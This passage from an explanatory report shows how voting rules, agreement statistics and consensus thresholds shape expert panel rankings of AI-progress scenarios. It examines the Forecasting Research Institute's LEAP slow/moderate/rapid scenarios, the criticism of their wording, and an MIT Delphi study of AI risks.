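- Rapid: 2 × 35 + 1 × 25 = 95
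- Slow: 2 × 40 = 80

The Borda count ranks the scenarios moderate, rapid, slow, the reverse of their order by first choices. Ordering them by average place (here 1.75, 2.05 and 2.20) always gives the same ranking, so an organiser who publishes average ranks is in effect using the Borda count. The method is suitable when panelists have ranked every scenario and the organiser wants every place to affect the result.

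The Marquis de Condorcet, a contemporary of Borda, compared options two at a time. If N(x, y) is the number of panelists who rank x above y, then x is a Condorcet winner if N(x, y) > N(y, x) for every other scenario y. Moderate beats slow by 60 to 40 and rapid by 65 to 35, so it is the Condorcet winner. Rapid beats slow by 60 to 40, so the majority order is moderate, rapid, slow, as it was under Borda's method. Slow would win under plurality because it has the most first choices, even though it loses to both other scenarios. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borda described this flaw of plurality in 1784.

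In a runoff, moderate drops out because slow and rapid have the most first choices. Moderate's 25 supporters move to rapid, which then beats slow by 60 to 40. Each of the three scenarios can therefore win under a familiar voting rule.

Moderate progress does well under Borda's and Condorcet's rules because nobody ranks it last. This often happens on a graded list, since people who expect slow progress usually find rapid progress least likely, and vice versa. A middle scenario can then come first even if few people consider it the most likely, as with the 25 here. "The panel ranked moderate progress first" would be true, but most readers would take it to mean that most panelists expect moderate progress.

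Sometimes no scenario beats every other one head to head, so there is no Condorcet winner. This happens if three panelists rank the scenarios, from most to least likely, as slow-moderate-rapid, moderate-rapid-slow and rapid-slow-moderate. Slow then beats moderate, moderate beats rapid and rapid beats slow, each by two to one. A cycle among these three grades can occur only if someone ranks moderate last, believing that both extremes are more likely. GO-Science's scenarios have no natural order, so no such condition limits cycles among them.

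Borda's and Condorcet's rules can also disagree. In an example of Condorcet's with 81 voters, A beats B by 41 to 40 and beats C easily, but B gets 109 Borda points and A only 101. Those who favour Condorcet's rule object to ranking B first when a majority places A above it. The mathematician Donald Saari defends ranking B first, arguing that 33 of the voters form groups whose orders make a cycle, like those of the three panelists above, and therefore cancel out. Among the remaining 48, B beats A by 28 to 20. Specialists have not settled the dispute.

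Whoever writes the list of scenarios can also sway the result. Suppose the organiser splits slow progress into "slow for lack of computing power" and "slow for lack of new ideas", and the 40 people who favoured slow progress divide evenly between them. Each version gets 20 first choices, so rapid progress now leads the plurality count with 35. Unlike partition dependence, this effect doesn't require anyone to change their beliefs.

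Under the Borda count, which gives a scenario one point for each scenario a panelist ranks below it, adding a scenario can raise the rank of a similar one. If 60 of 100 panelists find rapid progress more likely than slow progress and 40 disagree, rapid wins by 60 points to 40. If the organiser then adds "very slow" and everyone places it directly below slow, slow gets 140 points, rapid 120 and very slow 40. Slow now comes first, although the same 60 people still rank rapid above it. Adding a scenario doesn't change the majority between any two existing scenarios, provided panelists keep their views. This is a good reason to publish the pairwise majorities when the list's writers could easily have chosen different scenarios.

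### Kemeny rankings and the Plackett-Luce model

A Kemeny ranking is the order that departs least from the panel's answers as a whole. The Kendall tau distance d between two orders is the number of pairs that they put the opposite way round. For m panelists with the orders r₁, r₂, … rₘ, the Kemeny ranking is the order r that makes this total as small as possible:

D(r) = d(r, r₁) + d(r, r₂) + … + d(r, rₘ)

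The Kemeny ranking is the order with the fewest total disagreements across all pairs of scenarios. Of the 100 panelists, 35 disagree with the order moderate, rapid, slow about moderate and rapid, 40 about moderate and slow, and 40 about rapid and slow, for a total of 115. The totals for the other five orders run from 135 to 185, so moderate, rapid, slow is the Kemeny ranking. The Kemeny method always puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and it still produces a ranking if the majorities form a cycle. When three scenarios form a cycle, it overrules the narrowest majority.

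The Kemeny ranking fits best when there is one correct order and panelists perceive it with some error. This is because it is the most likely central order under the Mallows model, in which an order becomes rarer the further it lies from the centre (*Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, 2026). Assuming one correct order is reasonable when panelists rank scenarios by probability, since some panelists must be closer to the truth than others. It makes less sense for desirability, because people who want different futures need not be mistaken.

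Kemeny rankings are difficult to compute for long lists. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026) proves that the problem is hard even with only three rankings to combine, meaning that no known algorithm solves it quickly for every long list. This doesn't affect AI panels that rank five scenarios, because a computer can check all 120 possible orders.

The Plackett-Luce model gives each scenario a number as well as a place. Every scenario has a worth, written α, and the model treats a ranking as a series of choices. A panelist picks the top scenario with a probability proportional to its worth, then picks the next from those that remain. The probability of one particular order is therefore

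P(moderate, rapid, slow) = α(moderate) / [α(moderate) + α(rapid) + α(slow)] × α(rapid) / [α(rapid) + α(slow)]

The program presented in *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) finds the worths that make the panel's actual answers most probable. For the 100 panelists, these are 0.5 for moderate, 0.3 for rapid and 0.2 for slow. Sorting the scenarios by worth gives the model's most probable ranking (*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, 2017), which here is again moderate, rapid, slow.

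The model is useful when the list is long and each panelist has ranked only part of it, because the program can combine the partial rankings. It also estimates how uncertain each worth is, so a reader can tell whether the gap between two scenarios is more than noise. Researchers can extend such models with terms for an item's position in the list. But the worths are informative only if the model fits, and here it fits badly:

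| Order | Panelists | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| slow, moderate, rapid | 40 | 12.5 |
| rapid, moderate, slow | 35 | 21.4 |
| moderate, rapid, slow | 25 | 30.0 |
| moderate, slow, rapid | 0 | 20.0 |
| rapid, slow, moderate | 0 | 8.6 |
| slow, rapid, moderate | 0 | 7.5 |

The model predicts that half the panelists would put moderate first, twice as many as did, and that 36 would give rankings that nobody gave. It is wrong because it uses one set of worths for the whole panel, while these panelists belong to camps with different views. The software described in *PLMIX* (2016) can sort panelists into groups, each with its own worths. The program by Turner and colleagues can split the panel by known characteristics, such as profession, if rankings differ by those characteristics.

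### Measuring agreement with Kendall's W

A common measure of agreement between rankings is Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. To calculate it, the organiser adds up the places that each scenario received and looks at how far these rank sums lie from their average. If m panelists rank n scenarios, and S is the sum of the squared distances from the average, then

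W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Of the 100 panelists, 40 rank slow first and 60 rank it third, so its rank sum is 40 × 1 + 60 × 3 = 220. The rank sums for moderate and rapid are 175 and 205. The three sums average 200, so S = 20² + 25² + 5² = 1,050, and W = 12,600 / 240,000, or about 0.05. Moderate is the clear winner, beating each of the others with at least 60 per cent of the votes, but there is almost no agreement among the panelists.

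*Development and analysis of quality assessment tools* points out that the coefficient has no universal interpretation and calls values over 0.5 acceptable. In *Identification of Behavior Change Techniques and Engagement Strategies*, a study for a smartphone app to reduce drinking, 0.1 means very weak agreement, 0.3 weak, 0.5 moderate and 0.7 strong. A value of 0.05 is very low by either standard.

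It is still statistically significant. The usual test multiplies W by m(n − 1), the number of panelists times one less than the number of items, which gives 10.5 here and a p-value of about 0.005. That means the rankings are unlikely to be completely random, which is a much weaker claim than saying the panelists agree. Some researchers confuse the two. *Development of health emergency response capability evaluation framework for primary health institutions*, a Delphi study, reported a W between 0.16 and 0.20 in both rounds, noted that p was below 0.001, and called the degree of coordination satisfactory. Because the multiplier grows with the number of panelists and items, even weak agreement becomes significant in a large survey.

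A W near 0 can also result either from panelists answering at random or from two equal camps with opposite rankings, even if everyone within each camp agrees perfectly. Among the 100 panelists, the 40 who put slow first all gave the same ranking, so W is 1 within that group. It is 0.76 among the other 60. Dividing people by their answers is bound to raise agreement within the groups, so such a split is more convincing if the groups existed beforehand, such as AI researchers and superforecasters.

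### Consensus thresholds

*Strategic equity compensation*, a Delphi study about paying staff in company shares, describes Kendall's W as a representative way to assess expert consensus. It is rare in health research, where only 6 of the 287 studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed used W or a similar coefficient to define consensus. Most organisers instead set a percentage threshold, such as 75 per cent of the panel rating an item as essential. The organiser of an AI panel might ask members whether each scenario is essential for the government to prepare for.

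The threshold for consensus is largely arbitrary. In Schifano and Niederberger's review, thresholds ran from 40 to 100 per cent, with a median of 75, and one of the reviews covered by *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* found some as low as 20. Researchers mostly justify their choice by convention. *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture*, a plan for a Norwegian study of nursing staff, sets the threshold at 80 per cent because that is the strictest of three common choices. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* uses 85 per cent because its panel was small. Neither choice was based on how much harm a wrong decision would do, although that ought to matter. For example, a government might sensibly prepare for a catastrophic scenario that only 30 per cent of experts rate as essential.

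The same threshold can be strict or lenient depending on the rating scale. Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, asked 87 patients awaiting knee replacements to rate 19 possible goals of the operation on three scales. They counted how many goals enough patients had put in the top category, which was "main goal" on the three-point scale, "very important" on the five-point scale and any score from 7 to 9 on the nine-point scale. The results from the first of two surveys were:

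| Threshold | Three-point scale | Five-point scale | Nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| 70% | 15 | 9 | 16 |
| 75% | 14 | 6 | 15 |
| 80% | 11 | 1 | 15 |
| 90% | 4 | 0 | 11 |

When consensus required 80 per cent agreement, the same patients agreed on as few as one goal or as many as fifteen, depending on the rating scale. For example, 87, 74 and 98 per cent of them put better quality of life in the top category on the three scales. The results differ partly because the top category on the nine-point scale covers three of the nine scores. The statement that "80 per cent of experts agreed" therefore means little unless readers also know which answers counted as agreement.

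In a small panel, one person's vote can decide whether a scenario reaches consensus. If the threshold is 75 per cent, a panel of 12 needs nine votes, because eight is only 67 per cent. An organiser who picks the threshold after seeing the answers can also decide which scenarios pass. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* covers one review of 100 Delphi studies, in which 89 per cent had defined consensus in advance, and three other reviews in which only 43 to 47 per cent had.

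### Divided panels

A threshold can hide disagreement because it counts only the people on one side. If 70 per cent of a panel rate a scenario as critical and 30 per cent rate it as unimportant, it passes a 70 per cent threshold. A limit on the share who rate it as unimportant would prevent this. *A comprehensive mobility discharge assessment framework for older adults*, a plan for a Delphi study about leaving hospital, requires that at least 70 per cent of experts rate a factor as critical and at most 15 per cent rate it as not important.

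Another approach is to measure how spread out the answers are. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) reports a Delphi study in which the researchers ended the rounds once answers were stable, whether or not people agreed, to avoid forcing a consensus. If the middle half of the answers then covered more than one point on a five-point scale, they recorded a "stable plurality", meaning a lasting lack of consensus. This works for an even split but can miss a smaller camp. When 80 per cent of a panel answer 5 and 20 per cent answer 1, the middle half of the answers are all 5, so the result counts as perfect consensus. The standard deviation, which *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes as a possible inverse measure of consensus, would reflect the minority's answers, but it can be the same for two camps as for one broad spread of opinion.

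Averages are especially misleading for a divided panel. If half the panelists give Take-Off a 10 per cent chance by 2030 and the other half give it 90 per cent, both the mean and the median are 50 per cent, which no panelist chose. The median can also change sharply when one person changes their answer. If 51 people say 10 per cent and 50 say 90, the median is 10. If one person then moves from 10 to 90, the median becomes 90, but the mean rises by less than one percentage point.

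### Mean and median probabilities

Even when nobody switches camps, the choice between mean and median can reverse a ranking. Suppose the 100 panelists from the earlier example give probabilities instead of ranks, and that everyone with the same ranking gives the same numbers:

| Panelists | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 35 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 25 | 15% | 50% | 35% |
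| **Mean** | 35.25% | 33% | 31.75% |
| **Median** | 15% | 30% | 35% |

Ranking the scenarios by mean puts them in the order slow, moderate, rapid, and ranking them by median reverses that order. Slow has the highest mean because its 40 supporters are very confident. It has the lowest median because the other 60 panelists consider it unlikely, and the strength of the supporters' confidence does not affect the median.

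The means add up to 100 per cent, as they always do when each panelist's probabilities add up to 100. The medians add up to only 80, so an organiser would have to rescale them before presenting them as a set of probabilities. The mean also has an advantage when forecasts are scored by their squared error, a common method, because it never does worse than the panelists do on average, while the median can.

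*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) cautions that an equal-weight average of experts' probability distributions has no clear interpretation as anyone's belief. The mean is also easier to manipulate than the median. A panelist who thinks rapid progress has a 60 per cent chance, and wants the government to take it seriously, can raise the mean by answering 100 per cent. Her exaggeration doesn't change the median if 60 per cent was already above it.

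The mean and median differ most for unlikely catastrophes. If nine panelists give human extinction a 0.1 per cent chance and the tenth gives it 50 per cent, the median is 0.1 per cent and the mean is about 5 per cent. The mean is the better guide if the tenth panelist may know something the others don't, and the median is better if that person misread the question. The organiser may be able to tell which from the panelist's written reasons, but not from the numbers alone. Organisers can also show the panel every answer instead of an average. *Standardised outcomes in nephrology*, a plan for choosing what kidney research should measure, shows the full distribution of scores so that a summary figure doesn't hide major disagreement.

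## A case in detail: slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute has presented the same three scenarios of AI progress to experts, superforecasters and the public. It has published the full wording, which critics have examined closely, so the case shows how the choices described so far affect a real ranking.

The scenarios first appeared in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy and colleagues launched in June 2025. LEAP sends its members five or six questions about AI roughly every month. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of its first three surveys, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on AI policy. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) then used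 the scenarios in a separate survey about growth and jobs, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

### The descriptions and the question

Each description runs to four paragraphs and covers research, problem-solving, creativity, robotics and agency, which here means carrying out a task of many steps for someone. These are the main differences:

| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
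|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Rapid advances in areas such as solar cells, but no revolutions | Years of research take months, weeks or days |
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person about 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers could release after normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
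| Organising | Plans and books a family holiday | Runs business projects lasting several days | Runs a film studio as well as a very good chief executive |
| Cars | None drives itself everywhere | Drive anywhere a person can on roads | Also drive off-road, and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Load the dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing too |

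Panelists had to judge what AI could do, not how widely people used it. An ability counted only if AI was about as reliable as a professional and cost no more than the professional's pay for the same time. Panelists who expected fast progress in some areas and slow progress in others had to choose the scenario that fitted best overall.

LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. It did not ask how likely each scenario was. The institute plans to hold that vote in December 2030 and score the predictions against it. It promised a voting panel with about 40 per cent computer scientists and 10 per cent economists, whereas the 339 experts were 22 per cent computer scientists and 20 per cent economists. An economist who wanted a good score therefore had to predict mainly how people in other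 fields would vote. The instructions also asked panelists to select the scenario that best represented their own views, which is a different task from predicting how others would vote.

In both surveys, the published question text lists the scenarios in the order slow, moderate, rapid, and doesn't mention showing anyone a different order. Presumably everyone read about slow progress first and rapid progress last. If panelists tend to favour whatever they read first, rapid progress would do badly for that reason alone, and we can't tell from the results whether they were influenced by the order or really believed rapid progress was unlikely. Moderate progress may also have an advantage, because it is in the middle of the list and its description opens by calling it a "middle-of-the-road future".

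### What the panels answered

The average LEAP expert expected 28 per cent of panelists to choose slow progress and 23 per cent to choose rapid, which leaves about 49 per cent for moderate.

Karger and colleagues changed the question. They asked for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of an expert panel at the end of 2030. The whole survey took eight hours on average, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed it, about 3 per cent, despite pay of $100 an hour. After removing people who did not meet their criteria, they had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry and 25 from AI policy. They had hoped for 50 very well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, and got two. Because junior and European economists were over-represented, they gave the others more weight. These are the average probabilities, with medians in brackets:

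| Group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% (38.3%) | 47.4% (50%) | 14.0% (10%) |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 52 | 38.1% (30%) | 45.9% (50%) | 16.1% (15%) |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0% (40.5%) | 42.4% (46%) | 12.6% (10%) |
| Public | 401 | 40.8% (30%) | 41.0% (45%) | 18.1% (19%) |

All four groups considered rapid progress least likely. By the mean, economists and AI experts considered moderate progress most likely, superforecasters considered slow progress most likely, and the public rated the two about equally likely. By the median, every group considered moderate progress most likely. The means for slow progress are higher than the medians because some people were very confident in it. A quarter of the superforecasters gave it 66 per cent or more. The superforecasters' 2.6-point preference for slow progress could also easily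 be due to chance, because there were only 38 of them and their answers varied widely.

People disagreed far more within groups than between them. The average probability given to slow progress differed by only 7 points between the lowest group and the highest, but the middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 16.5 to 60 per cent. For rapid progress, the middle half of each group's answers fell somewhere between 5 and 25 per cent. This narrower range does not necessarily mean closer agreement, because small percentages have less room to differ. Someone who says 20 per cent still thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as someone who says 5 per cent.

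Karger and colleagues' main conclusion from these figures was that most respondents expect significant progress, because the average economist gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 61.4 per cent. One could just as well combine slow and moderate progress, which total 86 per cent, and report that economists do not expect rapid progress. Both statements are true, and the reader's impression depends on which scenario the writer groups with moderate progress.

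The two surveys are also not independent, because Karger and colleagues' participants read LEAP's preliminary result before answering. In that result, the average expert expected 29.8 per cent of the votes to go to slow progress, 47.9 to moderate and 22.3 to rapid. These numbers may have anchored the participants' answers. The median AI expert and the median member of the public both gave slow progress 30 per cent, almost exactly LEAP's figure, although people also tend to give round numbers. Economists and superforecasters gave rapid progress much less than 22 per cent, so they did not simply copy what they had read. To measure the influence, the researchers would have needed a group that had not seen the figures.

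LEAP's members answered a shortened version of Karger and colleagues' survey between 9 February and 2 March 2026, which allows a comparison. These are the medians from the two panels, without weighting:

| Group | Slow, Karger | Slow, LEAP | Moderate, Karger | Moderate, LEAP | Rapid, Karger | Rapid, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39.9% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| AI experts | 30% | 20% | 50% | 55% | 15% | 23% |
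| Superforecasters | 40.5% | 26% | 46% | 54% | 10% | 15% |
| Public | 30% | 28% | 45% | 49% | 19% | 20% |

Moderate progress ranks first in every group on both panels, but rapid progress does not always rank last. LEAP's 126 AI experts gave rapid progress a median of 23 per cent and slow progress 20 per cent. Whether rapid progress ranks last therefore depends partly on who is on the panel.

Karger and colleagues suggest that the results differ because LEAP recruited different people and questioned them later, when AI had advanced further. Economists made up 57 per cent of the experts in their survey and 23 per cent in LEAP's, but this difference cannot explain why LEAP's economists gave rapid progress twice the median probability that those in the other survey did. Many LEAP members had also already seen the scenarios in the question about votes, which may have affected their answers.

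The ranking mattered less to the economic forecasts than one might expect. The median economist predicted annual growth of 2.5 per cent up to 2030, and 3.3 per cent if AI progressed rapidly. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the economy came mostly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less from different beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive.

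### Does the slow scenario start too high?

The slow scenario involves a good deal of progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, argued that this scenario describes something close to artificial general intelligence, and that panelists had no way to say they expected less. In her view, the lowest scenario should have been one in which progress more or less stops. Starting higher could anchor panelists and pull all their answers towards faster progress.

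Her reading of the slow scenario is probably too strong, since it describes AI as an assistant whose novels need heavy rewriting. But the scenario was still well above what AI could do at the time. Karger and colleagues quizzed their participants on a measurement from August 2025, when the best model succeeded in about half of its attempts at software tasks that take a professional 2 hours and 17 minutes. In the slow scenario, AI completes about half of eight-hour freelance jobs, which are three and a half times as long. The comparison is rough because the measured tasks are not freelance jobs. Even so, it fits poorly with the first version of the LEAP report, in which Murphy and colleagues described slow progress as a plateau close to current levels. Readers of that description would have thought experts had judged a much less capable future than the scenario describes.

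Household robots were Bouchard's main example. Forecasters on the site Metaculus, whom she considers optimistic about AI, did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. But the slow scenario describes a less impressive robot that works in only some homes, is slower than most people, and needs occasional guidance.

Connacher Murphy, the LEAP report's first author, replied in the discussion below her post, speaking for himself, not the institute. He pointed out that the question is about the best match. If AI stalled in 2026, slow progress would still be the closest of the three descriptions, so a panelist who expected a stall could predict a large vote for it. He also said some panelists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. His team had tested versions that also described current abilities, but longer questions tire people and make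 their answers worse. Other LEAP questions cover a wider range of futures.

The best-match rule assigns every possible future to one of the three scenarios, but it does not remove the anchor. A panelist can understand the rule and still take the descriptions as a guide to what knowledgeable people expect, and the label "slow" strengthens that impression. Another commenter suggested defining slow progress as no significant improvement since 2025, and asking separately how capable AI already was. That would have kept disagreements about current capabilities out of the forecast.

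Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a large grant to the institute, doubted that the framing had much effect. He argued that if most panelists had thought the slow scenario very advanced, they would have given it far more than 28 per cent. Bouchard replied that nobody can tell how strong a framing effect is from one version of a question. If slow progress had received 95 per cent, one could have argued that the framing had not misled panelists, so no result would have counted as evidence of a problem. She is right that only a second version could settle the matter. Tereick's argument still has some force, because only a very powerful framing effect could hide a widespread belief that progress was about to stop.

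Murphy agreed that framing matters and said that LEAP included tests of it, whose results the institute would share. The institute's account of the April and May 2026 survey, published about half a year later, does not report any. An obvious test would show half of the panel an additional scenario without progress and compare the probability that each half assigns to rapid progress. Partition dependence might lower that probability somewhat even if the original list contained no anchor, so a drop alone would not establish anchoring.

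### Why a predicted vote is not a probability

In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress. But they had asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario, not how likely each scenario was. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast, in which a candidate predicted to get 55 per cent of the vote might have a 70 or 90 per cent chance of winning. Similarly, a panelist who is 51 per cent sure that 30 per cent of the panel will choose slow progress gives the same answer as one who is 99 per cent sure of it.

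Bouchard spotted the mistake, and a blogger who writes as titotal explained it in full and persuaded the institute to correct it. The report had mixed up three quantities:

- the chance that progress will be rapid
- the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice
- the share of panelists who will choose "rapid"

LEAP asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario. A footnote in the report described the answers as the chance that a scenario would be the most common choice, while the main text presented them as the chance of rapid progress.

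The difference can be large even for someone who reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, a panelist believes that rapid progress has a 23 per cent chance. She thinks that if it happens, there is a 90 per cent chance that the panel will choose "rapid". If it doesn't happen, there is still a 20 per cent chance that the panel will choose "rapid" by mistake. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

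0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

So she should answer 36 per cent, even though she thinks the chance is 23 per cent. If she expects the panel to be wrong 10 per cent of the time in either case, she should answer 28 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to LEAP's question if 90 and 20 per cent are the shares of panelists who would choose "rapid" in each case. With p for the panelist's belief, h for the share who choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and f for the share who choose it if progress is not, her expected vote v is

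v = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Solving for the belief gives

p = (v − f) / (h − f)

If a panelist expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" when it happens and 20 per cent when it doesn't, a predicted vote of 23 per cent corresponds to a belief of only 4 per cent. If the second share is 10 per cent, the belief is 16 per cent. The predicted vote is certain to equal the belief only if the panelist expects a unanimous and correct vote. The predicted vote can also be lower than the belief. If panelists are reluctant to call anything "rapid", so that 60 per cent choose it when it happens and 2 per cent when it doesn't, a belief of 23 per cent produces a predicted vote of 15 per cent.

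A panelist's best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. The panelist with shares of 90 and 20 per cent sees a 23 per cent chance that the vote will be 90 per cent and a 77 per cent chance that it will be 20 per cent. If the score depends on the squared error, as titotal says it does in LEAP, her best answer is the average, 36 per cent, even though she does not expect that vote. If it depended on the absolute error, her best answer would be 20 per cent. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a whole LEAP survey, including written reasons, so few are likely to have worked this out.

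In the discussion below Bouchard's post, one of LEAP's own forecasters said they had misread the number as the chance that a scenario would get the most votes, and called this decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. Others may have given their own probability of rapid progress, especially since the instructions asked about their own views. Nobody knows how many panelists interpreted the question each way. Murphy and colleagues had already dropped a different LEAP question, about AI tutoring in schools, because so many people misinterpreted it.

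The institute had a good reason to ask panelists about votes, because nobody will be able to measure in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can count votes and reward the panelists who predicted them best. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote both studies, added that the question is useful even with a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens, because asking about his colleagues gives the institute something other than his fixed opinion. Titotal replied that the institute cannot use a single number to separate what the panelist thinks about AI from what he thinks about his colleagues, and suggested also asking for his own probability, even though nobody could score it. LEAP already includes questions that it never intends to score, so adding this one would have been consistent with its practice.

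By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected the report, which now gives the result as the average expert's prediction that 23 per cent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It also made this change to *Introducing LEAP*, its online announcement, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the new wording for both the 23 and the 28 per cent on his blog. Karger told titotal that the point had no large effect on the report's results. That is fair for the report as a whole, which covers many other questions, but the effect on the ranking of the three scenarios is much greater.

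Karger and colleagues asked how likely each scenario was to be the most common choice, so panelists did not have to predict vote shares. They opened their survey in October 2025, before the criticism, so the new wording was not a response to it. The wording solves only part of the problem, because Titotal's example, in which a belief of 23 per cent leads to an answer of 36 per cent, applies to it exactly. Karger and colleagues still present the answers as the probability that each scenario will best describe the world.

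The change of wording also means that LEAP's original 23 per cent and the economists' 14 per cent measure different things. Someone who is sure that the votes will split 28, 49 and 23 should give moderate progress a 100 per cent chance of being the most common choice. Real panelists are less sure, but one would still expect the leading scenario to get a higher figure under the new wording. Instead, moderate progress had about 49 per cent in LEAP and 47.4 per cent among the economists. This is weak evidence because different people answered the two surveys, but it is what one would see if many panelists ignored the wording and reported how likely they found each scenario.

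### The scenarios and AI progress since 2025

Software is the easiest area in which to compare the scenarios with events. In August 2025, the best model completed tasks 2 hours and 17 minutes long about half the time. In May 2026, METR reported that a new model completed tasks 3 hours and 6 minutes long with 80 per cent success, so the tasks it completes about half the time must be longer still. AI had therefore moved a good way towards the eight-hour jobs of the slow scenario, with more than four years to go.

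Progress in software is no evidence that robots can load a dishwasher or that cars can drive themselves anywhere. In 2030, each panelist will have to weigh such areas against one another, and the question gives no weights. Two panelists who agree on what AI can do may still vote differently because one cares more about software and the other about robots.

This progress weakens Bouchard's claim that the slow scenario was too advanced to be a sensible minimum, at least for software. It doesn't affect her concern about anchoring, which would apply even if the scenario proved accurate.

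The latest ranking above comes from a survey that ended on 2 March 2026, and panelists' expectations of AI have risen since LEAP began. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. The median expert also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. The slow scenario requires AI to complete only about half of such tasks. A panel answering the three-scenario question today might well give slow progress a lower probability than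 before, though it could still rank rapid progress last because of what that scenario requires of robots.

The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to use slow and rapid progress as conditions for other forecasts. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that losses from cybercrime by 2031 would be about 52 per cent higher with rapid progress than with slow. If "slow" still has its original description, even the slow scenario involves a good deal of progress.

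## What other expert and lay panels have answered

Slow, moderate and rapid progress differ only in speed. Other organisers have asked panels about the harms AI could do, the balance of power between countries, and the ways AI could lead to catastrophe. Their questions differ too much to combine the answers into one ranking, but some worries recur across panels.

### Experts on 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. The Delphi study had rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance to take part. Most who gave their region came from Europe or North America, and only nine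 said they worked for a company that builds the most advanced AI.

The 24 risks are categories of harm, such as fraud or environmental damage, not complete scenarios. Several can happen at once, so their probabilities don't have to add up to 100 per cent. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something the researchers considered comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this twice, first for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new precautions against AI risks, and then for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations add cost-effective precautions.

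These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Experts in the area | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
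| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can deceive people, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the AI's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems. "False information" covers only errors that AI spreads unintentionally, since deliberate disinformation has its own category.

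The top five risks are within 0.05 points of each other on a five-point scale, and the top three are tied to two decimal places. The study's summaries shorten the list differently. The executive summary lists four risks as the most severe and omits competitive dynamics, which is tied for first. A heading in the online version, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists only the three tied risks.

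The confidence intervals in the table are for the chance of catastrophe, not for average severity. All five overlap between 16.9 and 18.1 per cent. This doesn't prove that the risks are equally likely to cause a catastrophe. The gap of almost 9 percentage points between dangerous capabilities and false information is probably too large to be due to chance, but the half-point gap between dangerous capabilities and weapons is too small to show which is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

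#### Average severity and the chance of catastrophe

Two risks can have the same average severity but very different chances of catastrophe. Suppose an expert divides her points for one risk equally between substantial harm (3) and severe harm (4). The average is 3.5, and she gives catastrophe (5) no chance. If she divides her points for another risk equally among levels 2, 3, 4 and 5, the average is also 3.5, but she gives catastrophe a 25 per cent chance.

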